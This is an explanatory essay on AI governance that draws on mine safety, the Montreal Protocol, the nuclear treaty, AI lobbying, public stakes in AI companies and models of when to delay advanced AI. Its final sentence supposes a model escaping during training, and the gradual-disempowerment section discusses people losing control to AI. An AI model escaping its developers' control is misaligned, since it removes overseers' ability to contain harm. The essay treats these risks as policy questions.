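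Workers' compensation also redistributed less than it seemed to. Employers recovered part of the cost by paying non-union workers less, though they were less able to do this with unionised workers. Fishback and Kantor argue that workers still gained, because they could not easily have bought such good insurance themselves. But the incentive for safety did not depend on making workers richer, because each accident avoided would save the employer money even if workers paid for the whole scheme through lower wages.

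### Power to stop the work

Trade unions gave miners some control over how dangerous their work was. Under United Mine Workers contracts, safety committees could inspect mines, accompany government inspectors and, in extreme cases, shut down dangerous sections.

*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared union and non-union mines using records from 2,645 underground American coal mines between 1993 and 2010. It adjusted for differences in size, age, productivity, region and past safety records. The table gives the main estimates for hours worked underground.

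| Outcome | Difference at union mines |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 65% lower |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures and burns | 24% lower |
| All reported injuries | 15% higher |
| Other injuries, including gradual ones | 35% higher |

The 95% confidence intervals are 29% to 83% for the reduction in deaths and 14% to 32% for the reduction in traumatic injuries. Morantz suspects that the higher figures for other injuries reflect better reporting. Miners who fear their boss may not report an injury like a sore back, whereas a death is hard for a company to hide.

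Union mines may also have been safer for reasons other than the union. Morantz had no data on the age, experience or pay of the miners at each mine. But earlier researchers thought dangerous mines were more likely to unionise, which would make the union's benefit look smaller than it was. Among mines that gained or lost a union, deaths were still about 62% lower under the union, but traumatic injuries were only about 10% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Morantz gives these results little weight because many of those mines had been through other upheavals, such as a change of owner.

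The lower rate of traumatic injuries became clear only after the late 1990s, though the union had held many of its powers for decades. Morantz suggests that the union most likely needed a long time to train enough members to use those powers well.

Compensating miners after an accident did not give them the power to prevent one. They still worked under dangerous roofs and had the same reason to hurry. The union studies suggest that giving miners power over hazards did more for safety. Boal found that the union reduced deaths in the early twentieth century too, with little effect on the pace of work. Without such power, safety laws could work against miners. Fishback found that large coal companies pressed for rules that the authorities enforced more against workers than against managers.

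A frontier lab is more like a factory than a coal mine in this respect, because the lab can prevent an accident much more cheaply than the people it might harm. Making labs pay for the damage they cause should therefore encourage caution without making the public careless. This incentive is weaker for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. Giving the public a share of the profits does not necessarily give it control over safety decisions. The 5% of its shares that Anthropic has promised, for instance, would not by itself let the recipients stop a dangerous release.

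### Paying countries to protect the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut CFC use. Developing countries that used less than 300 grams of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years.

China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) explains that they wanted rich countries to pay for the switch to safer chemicals. Rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but used 88% of its CFCs. The grace period did not meet this demand, and it left a large gap in the agreement. Even if China, India, Indonesia and Brazil had joined and obeyed the rules, their expected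 growth could have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level.

UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that the UN Environment Programme's director, Mostafa Tolba, told governments in London there could be no meaningful agreement without incentives for the countries still outside the protocol. Members already made and used over 90% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled, but two of the countries outside had over a third of the world's people. Governments then created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying, and strengthened the promise to share substitute technologies. Britain offered the fund at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major users of the chemicals joined the protocol.

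The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reported that the fund would have up to $240 million for its first three years, and that China and India had announced during the London talks that they intended to join the Montreal Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* counts 17 countries that joined in the year or so after June 1990. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

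Members had also agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and India in particular wanted to avoid these sanctions. Pfluger still considers the payments and technology the main reason both countries joined. The case is strong evidence that sharing costs can bring countries into a safety agreement. It is weaker evidence that this agreement would have failed without cost sharing, because we can't know whether sanctions alone would have been enough.

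By 2025, governments had pledged about $5.1 billion to the fund, and it had approved about $4.5 billion in spending, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. It has helped 144 countries. But the fund distributed money more according to chemical use than poverty. Countries that used little of the chemicals received about $350 million of the approved funds, compared with $3.7 billion for larger users.

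Members now also use the protocol to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all the countries taking part have met their first targets. But support from richer countries may be weakening. Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund* put the funding package agreed in 2023 at $1 billion. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, governments agreed on $695 million for the next three years, of which only $360 million was new money. During the talks, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's technical advisers had estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed.

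Payments haven't removed the need for checks either. Scientists measuring the atmosphere still find a gap between observed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and the amounts countries report.

The ozone problem was also unusually well suited to such a deal. Companies could make substitutes, and the fund could estimate what a factory would spend on switching to them. It is much harder to put a price on what a country loses by forgoing a powerful AI system, especially if the system could give it a military advantage.

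### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept international inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries able to supply it agreed to help. All members, including the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, also promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, which would put them on equal terms.

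Suppliers only partly kept the promise to share technology. Many countries without nuclear weapons received reactors, training and radioactive materials for medicine. But after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, suppliers restricted the most sensitive exports, such as uranium enrichment plants. In 2008, they allowed nuclear trade with India, so it gained a major benefit of the treaty without signing it or giving up its weapons.

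The nuclear powers have done worse on disarmament. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 in the mid-2020s, mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled weapons during and after the end of the Cold War. But all the nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons and are modernising them. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

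The bargain has nevertheless mostly held. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining in 1991.

The treaty may not be the main reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. American protection gave Germany and Japan less reason to build their own, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Countries also benefit directly when their neighbours stay non-nuclear. These incentives help explain how such an unequal agreement survived, and its survival is evidence against the claim that a safety treaty must be fair to work. The unfairness still causes problems. Members failed to agree on a final document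 at their review conferences in 2015 and 2022, and disputes over disarmament have weakened support for stricter inspections.

Sharing peaceful nuclear technology also helped some countries to build bombs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, found that countries with nuclear energy programmes rarely went on to acquire nuclear weapons, partly because other governments watched them more closely and could threaten sanctions. Both findings can be right, because civilian help can make a bomb easier to build and an attempt easier to detect and punish.

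### What poorer countries want from AI

African governments mostly talk about AI as a way to develop their economies. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and statements from ten African countries and the African Union, as well as the AI strategies of 13 countries and the union. They rated the emphasis on development as high in all 14 strategies, but attention to safety as high only in Nigeria's and Morocco's, and as low in six.

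The governments that did discuss safety concentrated on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. They said little about the concentration of power or the dangers of increasingly capable systems. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and a government may promise more in a strategy than it can deliver. Still, the pattern suggests that many African governments would see access to AI as the main benefit of an agreement, and safety rules as a condition they must accept to get it.

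Their requests follow the same priorities. The Africa Declaration on AI, which governments adopted in Kigali in April 2025, called for a $60 billion fund to develop AI on the continent. India made wider access to computing power, data and models a central aim of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, whose agenda also covered safe and trusted AI. The summit produced a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI, which did not require anyone to provide access or to accept safety rules in return.

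Poorer countries also have their own reasons to want safe AI. Before the summit, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argued in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that safety makes lasting development possible. They cite a 2022 cyberattack that hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and, by their figure, cost about 2.4% of the country's yearly output. If more capable AI makes such attacks easier, help with cybersecurity could be worth more to some governments than access to the newest model. Rich countries could also share that help without spreading much danger.

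### Trading access for safety

In 2024, Cullen O'Keefe, who had led the work on the windfall clause, proposed a bargain called *Chips for Peace*. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also restrict exports of AI chips, among other measures, to prevent outsiders from undermining the rules. Like the Montreal Protocol, the proposal combines benefits with trade restrictions. Its purpose is to keep countries inside an agreement, whereas sharing profits among rival labs is meant to make developers less eager to win.

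The Biden administration tried something narrower in January 2025, when it issued a rule that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy but allowed more for data centres that met American security standards. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, so it provides little evidence of whether such a trade would work. Its conditions also dealt mainly with theft and diversion of chips and models, and much less with whether the models were safe.

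An obvious objection is that spreading AI also spreads the ability to do harm, as the reactor in India did. How serious this is depends on what countries share:

| What countries share | Main danger | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The recipient spends it on unsafe AI | Only by stopping future payments |
| Use of a model on the developer's computers | Criminals misuse it | Yes, and the developer can monitor use |
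| Chips and data centres | The recipient trains or runs dangerous models | Only in part, by withholding repairs and new chips |
| A model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Users remove its safeguards | No |

The safest way to share a powerful model is to let users access it on the developer's own computers, because the developer can cut off anyone who breaks the rules. But this leaves the recipient dependent on a foreign company and its government, so it may be the least attractive option for the countries that suppliers want to persuade. India pushed for technology transfer in the ozone talks because it had a similar fear of relying on chemicals it could not make.

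Countries could reduce this conflict by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and letting an independent body decide whether a user has broken the safety rules. Like the mine committees' right to close a dangerous section, this would transfer a limited power, and it would depend on good governance in both the supplier and the independent body. Suppliers could also share medicines or better crops developed with AI, which would give poorer countries some of the gains without spreading the most dangerous models.

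### Does an agreement need poorer countries?

An agreement to limit the training of frontier models could begin without most poorer countries. The United States and China build nearly all of these models, and a few richer economies, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, supply crucial chips or the equipment to make them. If these governments agreed, a country without advanced chips could do little to break the limits. Paying 140 other countries would not solve the harder problem of getting the United States and China to agree.

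The Montreal Protocol's members already accounted for over 90% of the chemicals it controlled in 1990, but CFC factories were easy enough to build that outsiders could have undone the agreement. An AI agreement could face the same problem. Suppose, for illustration, that it covers 95% of the world's relevant computing power and holds that amount constant, while computing power outside the agreement doubles every year. Outsiders would have half the total in a little over four years. They would need chips to grow that fast, so strict export controls would delay the problem. Better algorithms could bring it forward by reducing the computing power needed to build a dangerous model.

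Companies might also move to countries outside the agreement, as steamboat owners once chose the most lenient inspector on their route. A poor country with cheap electricity could attract data centres by promising not to inspect them. To prevent this, members could refuse to send chips there or pay the country to accept inspections. Paying may be cheaper than it sounds, since the inspectors would need to cover only large data centres.

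Preventing misuse requires far more countries to cooperate from the start. A criminal can run a downloaded model almost anywhere, and an engineered virus would not stay in the country where it was released. Rich countries would therefore have a selfish reason to pay for disease surveillance and cybersecurity in places that will never train a frontier model.

The poorest countries might still receive little. The ozone negotiators worked hardest to win over China and India because those countries could have wrecked the agreement. An AI fund built on the same reasoning would pay most to countries with the chips, energy or expertise to become dangerous. It could prevent disasters while leaving global inequality much as it was.

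## Does inequality make it harder to pass and keep AI safety rules?

Inspections, liability laws and treaties help only if governments adopt them and keep them in force. Some writers fear that extreme inequality prevents this. They argue that a few people and companies become very rich and use their money to influence the law, which weakens safety rules and makes AI more dangerous.

The first link is the easiest to establish. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared today's fortunes with John D. Rockefeller's in the Gilded Age and had argued that most of AI's economic effect was still to come. Forbes estimated that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders was worth about $3.7 billion. But a country can have very rich AI companies without great inequality between households, for instance if pension funds own most of the shares. Evidence that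 AI companies influence the law is therefore evidence about corporate power, and only partly about inequality in general.

### Whose preferences become law?

The best-known evidence for the second link is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US federal policy between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated the influence of people on middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and 43 powerful interest groups. Each figure in the table estimates how much the chance of adoption, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes as a group's support rises from its lowest possible level to its highest.

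| Group | Considered alone | With the other two held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| People on middle incomes | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent people | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Middle-income people often got what they wanted, but their support made almost no difference to policy once Gilens and Page controlled for what affluent people and interest groups wanted. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported.

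Critics replied that rich and middle-income people rarely want different things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or about 90%. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rich's success rate runs from about 46% to 60%, so their advantage could be due to chance. Omar Bashir also pointed out that the original model explains only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes, and argued that its method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens.

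Gilens and Page answered that people who get their way only when the rich agree with them have little power of their own. That is a fair point about democracy, but the critics' finding matters more for predicting which laws pass. The data also reveal little about the influence of billionaires, because the study used the 90th income percentile to represent the rich, and a household at that level earned about $146,000 in 2012.

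Rich and middle-income people seem to agree on AI safety, as they do on many issues. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Even if the other 9% all belonged to the richest fifth of the population, 55% of that fifth would still want guardrails. But "guardrails" is vague, and people who want them may disagree about a particular bill.

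If safety bills fail despite this support, unequal influence among ordinary voters is a poor explanation. Two other findings from Gilens and Page fit better. Business groups had nearly twice the estimated influence of mass-membership groups, and American government tends to leave the law as it is. Even when four in five Americans wanted a change, they got it only about 43% of the time.

### What AI companies spend

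OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million. The growth comes largely from newer companies. In the first half of the year, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

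These sums are tiny for OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors value at close to $1 trillion each. A company worth a hundredth as much could easily afford the same lobbyists, so even very heavy redistribution would not stop the lobbying. Limiting lobbying directly would do more and is a much narrower reform.

Personal fortunes matter more in elections. American law lets groups called super PACs raise and spend unlimited amounts, as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors before the 2026 congressional elections. The campaign group argues that this money drowns out the public. Two networks of super PACs received much of it, and they want different laws:

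| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

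Bores co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in 2026. His race became the most expensive fight between the networks. The side that wanted stricter rules spent more and still lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the other side didn't gain an opponent of regulation.

The networks did no better in November. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, and that most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of a Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had mocked her as "Data Center Darline". These losses are weak evidence about whether money can sway elections, because Democrats won control of Congress that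 night and many Republicans would have lost anyway.

Donors can also gain influence without changing who wins, and counting wins and losses misses this. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and that the largest network was mostly spending in safe seats. Donating to a candidate who is sure to win may make that candidate more willing to listen to the donor later. A legislator who watched millions of dollars go into attacks on Bores might also avoid the subject of AI safety, even if nobody spends anything against that legislator.

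### When rich founders ask for rules

Some of the industry's money supports regulation. Anthropic has funded a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit does not spend the money on elections. The company says it wants more openness about how developers manage risk, export controls on AI chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It says effective governance would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

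Sceptics suspect that big AI companies support safety rules out of self-interest. Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, published in the Washington Examiner, that these companies don't need to capture such regulations because they originated them. A compliance bill of $10 million a year, for example, would be minor for a company worth $1 trillion but could keep a startup out of the market.

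A rule that protects large companies from competition may still make AI safer. In Gan's race model, cutting the number of labs from three to two lowered the risk of catastrophe. Wealthy founders' support for safety rules counts against the claim that concentrated wealth always weakens them. It also leaves the public dependent on what a few founders happen to believe.

### What happened to the bills

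New York and California are among the most unequal American states by income, yet both have passed laws on frontier AI, so high inequality does not make safety laws impossible. Money may still have weakened these laws. Technology companies pressed New York's governor for changes to the RAISE Act, and the final version cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Companies have had less success in Congress when they have asked for something new. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed a pause on state AI regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* argued for it, quoting a startup group that called the cost of obeying many different state laws a complete barrier to entry. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order that aimed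 to stop states from regulating AI and threatened the federal funds of those that did. Senator Murphy's office announced a bill to repeal the order, and he accused Trump of protecting the profits of billionaire friends.

Supporters of federal safety rules also failed to pass two bills in September 2026. Senators blocked Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). On 29 September, the day Trump and company leaders signed the voluntary White House Accord, Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Cruz objected, which stopped the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

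Negotiators from both parties had been working on a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have made AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and let the federal government block unsafe models. In exchange, the draft would have overridden state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

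The failed votes are weak evidence of how many senators opposed the bills, because Kennedy and Warner both used unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Even if each of 100 senators independently had only a 1% chance of objecting, a bill would pass just 37% of the time.

Cruz also had his own reasons to object. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he considers even testing regimes unnecessary at best and harmful at worst. He likened official guidance on good practice to "something out of Orwell". The industry may give money to politicians because they already hold such views. To show that money changed a vote, researchers would need to see legislators change position after receiving donations, or compare similar legislators with different donors.

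The president is another obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry bought influence with him through large donations to his 2025 inauguration, though he may have favoured light regulation anyway. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they have turned their attention to AI. Trump can still veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

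### How much would a better law help?

The last link, from weak rules to less safety, has historical support. Boiler explosions fell clearly below their earlier trend only after Congress replaced a weak steamboat law with a strong one. But making a useful law more likely to pass reduces risk by less than the law itself would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety law would cut the chance of a disaster from 10% to 5% and has a 40% chance of passing. The overall risk is then 8%. If a reform of political spending raised the law's chances to 60%, the risk would fall to 7%. That reduction would be worthwhile, but a large political change would have removed only an eighth of the risk. A broader fall in inequality would probably reduce the risk by less, because it would affect the law's chances less directly.

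### If governments no longer need workers

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues connect economic power to safety. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them to function. A government needs workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out its orders, and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. In the United States, more than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages.

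If AI gradually does this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff lose customers to those that do not, and a government that keeps human soldiers falls behind its rivals. Tax revenue then comes from AI companies, so the government has less to lose if its people are poor, ill or angry. Companies with more money can also shape culture and law, which speeds up the change. People could permanently lose control over their future through a series of decisions that each seemed sensible, without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling.

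If this is right, passing a safety law is not enough, because the pressure that made legislators pass it may disappear. One objection is that democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, because pensioners vote. That suggests people can keep political power without being economically useful, at least while governments respect elections. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that no country has yet tested what happens when it doesn't need workers.

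Oil states offer a rough test because some of their governments get most of their revenue from oil and need little tax from their citizens, though they still need people for nearly everything else. The evidence on whether oil wealth weakens democracy is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they come first.

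People could also use AI to defend their interests, for example by having it monitor officials or explain a complicated bill. They may notice what is happening while they still have the power to stop it. The danger is plausible, but the argument doesn't include a good estimate of how likely it is or how soon it might happen.

Redistribution would solve only part of this problem. A yearly payment could replace lost wages, but the people who received it would have nothing to withhold if the government cut it off. They would also need secure political rights.

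### Backlash and dependence

Economic insecurity has already made AI less popular. According to *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), technology companies accounted for nearly a third of American layoffs in the first half of 2026. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that November. In this case, people who felt threatened demanded stricter rules.

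However, the rules they demanded may have little to do with safety. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, people who opposed data centres near their homes mainly gave environmental and quality-of-life reasons. A local ban may just move a data centre to another state, where its owner can train the same model.

Insecurity can also make people defend an industry. The sociologists Shannon Bell and Richard York found that coal companies in West Virginia kept local loyalty through advertising and sponsorship even as machines replaced most miners. A town that relies on a data centre for much of its tax revenue might likewise oppose a rule that threatened to close it. The effect of poverty on AI rules depends partly on whether poor people see the industry as a source of income or a threat to it.

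### A public share in AI companies

Several plans would give the public a share of AI companies, making it partly dependent on them. The table compares three. For scale, the last column shows the value of the shares per American, assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic are worth $1 trillion each and that there are 340 million Americans. It excludes all other companies.

| Plan | Terms | Status in early December 2026 | Value per American |
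|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge | 5% of its own shares to a public benefit fund | A company promise, short on detail | About $150 |
| OpenAI's proposal | Leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds | A suggestion with no legal force | About $300 |
| Senator Sanders's bill | AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund | Proposed in June 2026, not law | About $2,900 |

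*Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the companies present these plans as a response to the disruption AI could bring to jobs. Sam Altman made OpenAI's proposal in July, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). *Anthropic pledges more than €170 million to study AI's impact on jobs* (Mealha, 2026) reports that Amodei has also suggested that taxes on AI companies could one day pay for a universal basic income. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, or about $21 billion by Forbes's estimate. The donations would reduce their fortunes, but they could still choose which causes to support.

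In a Verasight survey of 1,690 American adults, 69% supported the most radical plan, which would force AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. Stanciuc notes that the wording may have affected the answers, and that critics object to the loss of property rights and the risk to investment. Trump has also shown interest in a fund, promising that "the public will become very rich".

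None of this makes AI safer by itself. In the race models, a 5% share does little to slow developers down, and even 50% may do nothing if it falls equally on winners and losers. The effect on safety depends more on who controls the shares. A fund with half the ordinary votes in a company could normally choose the company's directors and tell them to delay a dangerous model. A fund with 5% could ask questions at meetings but would need other shareholders' support to change anything. If the shares had no votes, the public would receive money but have no say in the company's decisions. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board, so even a large shareholder might have limited control.

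A public fund could also make the government less willing to regulate. Zuckerman warns in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that it may simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition. The danger is much greater with a large stake, because every delay for safety testing would cost the government more. The federal government already takes 21% of a profitable company's taxable income in corporate tax. If it also owned 5% of the company, its total claim on each extra dollar of profit would rise to about 25 cents, and if it owned 50%, to about 60 cents.

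Earlier technologies give reason to take this conflict seriously. The Soviet and Japanese nuclear regulators belonged to authorities that promoted nuclear power, and Chinese aviation became safer only after the regulator stopped running the airlines. But public ownership can work if a separate body handles safety. Norway's government owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, and in 2004 it split the offshore safety regulator from the agency that manages the country's oil resources.

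Norway also invests its oil revenue in thousands of companies around the world, through a fund worth over $2 trillion. An American fund could similarly sell its AI shares gradually and buy a mix of others. The public's income would then depend less on AI companies' growth, and the fund would lose money if an AI disaster damaged the rest of the economy. But the fund would lose its votes in AI companies as it sold their shares. To keep a public say in how those companies are run, the government could pay the dividends to the public but give the votes to an independent safety body, which would have no financial reason to hurry.

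## Should social reform come before advanced AI?

Japan replaced its nuclear regulator within two years of the Fukushima accident, but making a whole society more equal and honest usually takes decades. AI labs release new frontier models every few months. If wide reform is a precondition for safe AI, people must either delay advanced AI for decades or accept the danger of building it before those reforms are complete.

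A government could try to avoid this dilemma by making only narrow reforms, or by slowing AI development without stopping it. The best choice depends partly on how much each reform would reduce the risk and how long it would take.

### A test for waiting

Let p₀ be the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives without reform, and p₁ the chance if it arrives after reform. Other dangers, such as nuclear war, could cause a catastrophe with probability b in each year of waiting. Waiting T years improves the odds of survival if

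(1 − p₁)(1 − b)^T > 1 − p₀

The left side is the chance of surviving both the wait and the AI that follows. The table gives the longest worthwhile wait when the risk without reform is 10%. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these risks.

| AI risk after reform | Longest wait if b is 0.1% | Longest wait if b is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 22 years | 4 years |
| 5% | 54 years | 11 years |
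| 1% | 95 years | 19 years |

A quick, narrow reform can give a better chance of survival than a slow, broad one. If the yearly risk from causes other than AI (b) is 0.1%, a narrow reform that takes two years and cuts the AI risk to 8% gives a 91.8% chance of survival. A broad reform that takes 40 years and cuts the AI risk to 5% gives a 91.3% chance.

If safe AI is impossible without reform, p₀ is 100% and a wait of any length is worthwhile. Someone who believes the necessity claim literally should therefore want to delay AI. The contribution claim justifies waiting only if reform is effective and fast enough, and the evidence from disasters and accidents is too rough to estimate p₁.

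The test also assumes that safe AI would remove all the other dangers. If it removed only half of them, the 22 years would become 44. If it removed none, people would face those dangers whether they waited or not, so waiting would not reduce their chance of survival.

Reform may reduce the risk gradually instead of all at once. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) uses a similar trade-off to find the best time to deploy AGI. That time comes when another year of safety progress would improve the odds of a good outcome by no more than other dangers would worsen them.

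### Rivals, failed reforms and lost benefits

Waiting is less attractive if rivals go ahead. Suppose one country waits ten years for a reform that would cut the risk from 10% to 8%, while a careless rival that built AI in the meantime would run a 15% risk. With b at 0.1%, waiting improves the odds only if the rival is more than about 82% likely to hold back too. Reform can also fail, and even with no rival, it would need about a 45% chance of success to justify the wait.

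The test counts only humanity's survival and leaves out what people would lose while they waited. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the Armstrong race model, focuses on that loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, could cure ageing and raise people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would increase average remaining life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%.

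Under the same assumptions, a reform that cut the risk from 10% to 8% would justify a delay of only about 11 months. Even a reform that removed the risk would justify little more than four years, because the calculation assumes that 2.5% of the people alive today would die in each year of waiting. That rate is too high for the near future. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the justified delays would be two or three times as long. If AI added only 20 years to each life, removing the risk would justify a wait of about 14 years, even at the 2.5% death rate.

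Bostrom argues that people who are poor, old or sick should generally prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A society that gave priority to its worst-off members for the sake of equity would therefore build it sooner.

But this assumes that poor people would receive the benefits, and Bostrom leaves aside how countries and individuals would share them. Suppose a poor person has a one in ten chance of getting the life-extending treatments today, but would certainly get them after ten years of reform. With AI risks of 10% before the reform and 8% after it, Bostrom's other assumptions give this person a life expectancy of 158 more years if AI comes now and about 1,010 if it comes after the reform. Waiting is much better for this person if nobody could widen access after the launch.

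The calculation also counts only people already alive. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. An introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cautions that the paper leaves out this perspective and other important factors.

### Learning before going further

Delay can make AI safer even if society stays the same, because people learn about the danger. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023) model a technology that raises productivity but might also allow disastrous misuse. Industries that adopt it can't easily go back, so early adopters commit themselves before they know the risk. The best policy is usually to start slowly and speed up as experience suggests that the technology is safe. If the possible damage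 grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can even be a reason for slower adoption. Unregulated companies adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage.

This is an argument for regulating the use of AI, which a government can do without reforming society. It works less well for a danger that arises inside a lab, because a model that escaped during training could do harm before any hospital or bank had decided whether to adopt it.

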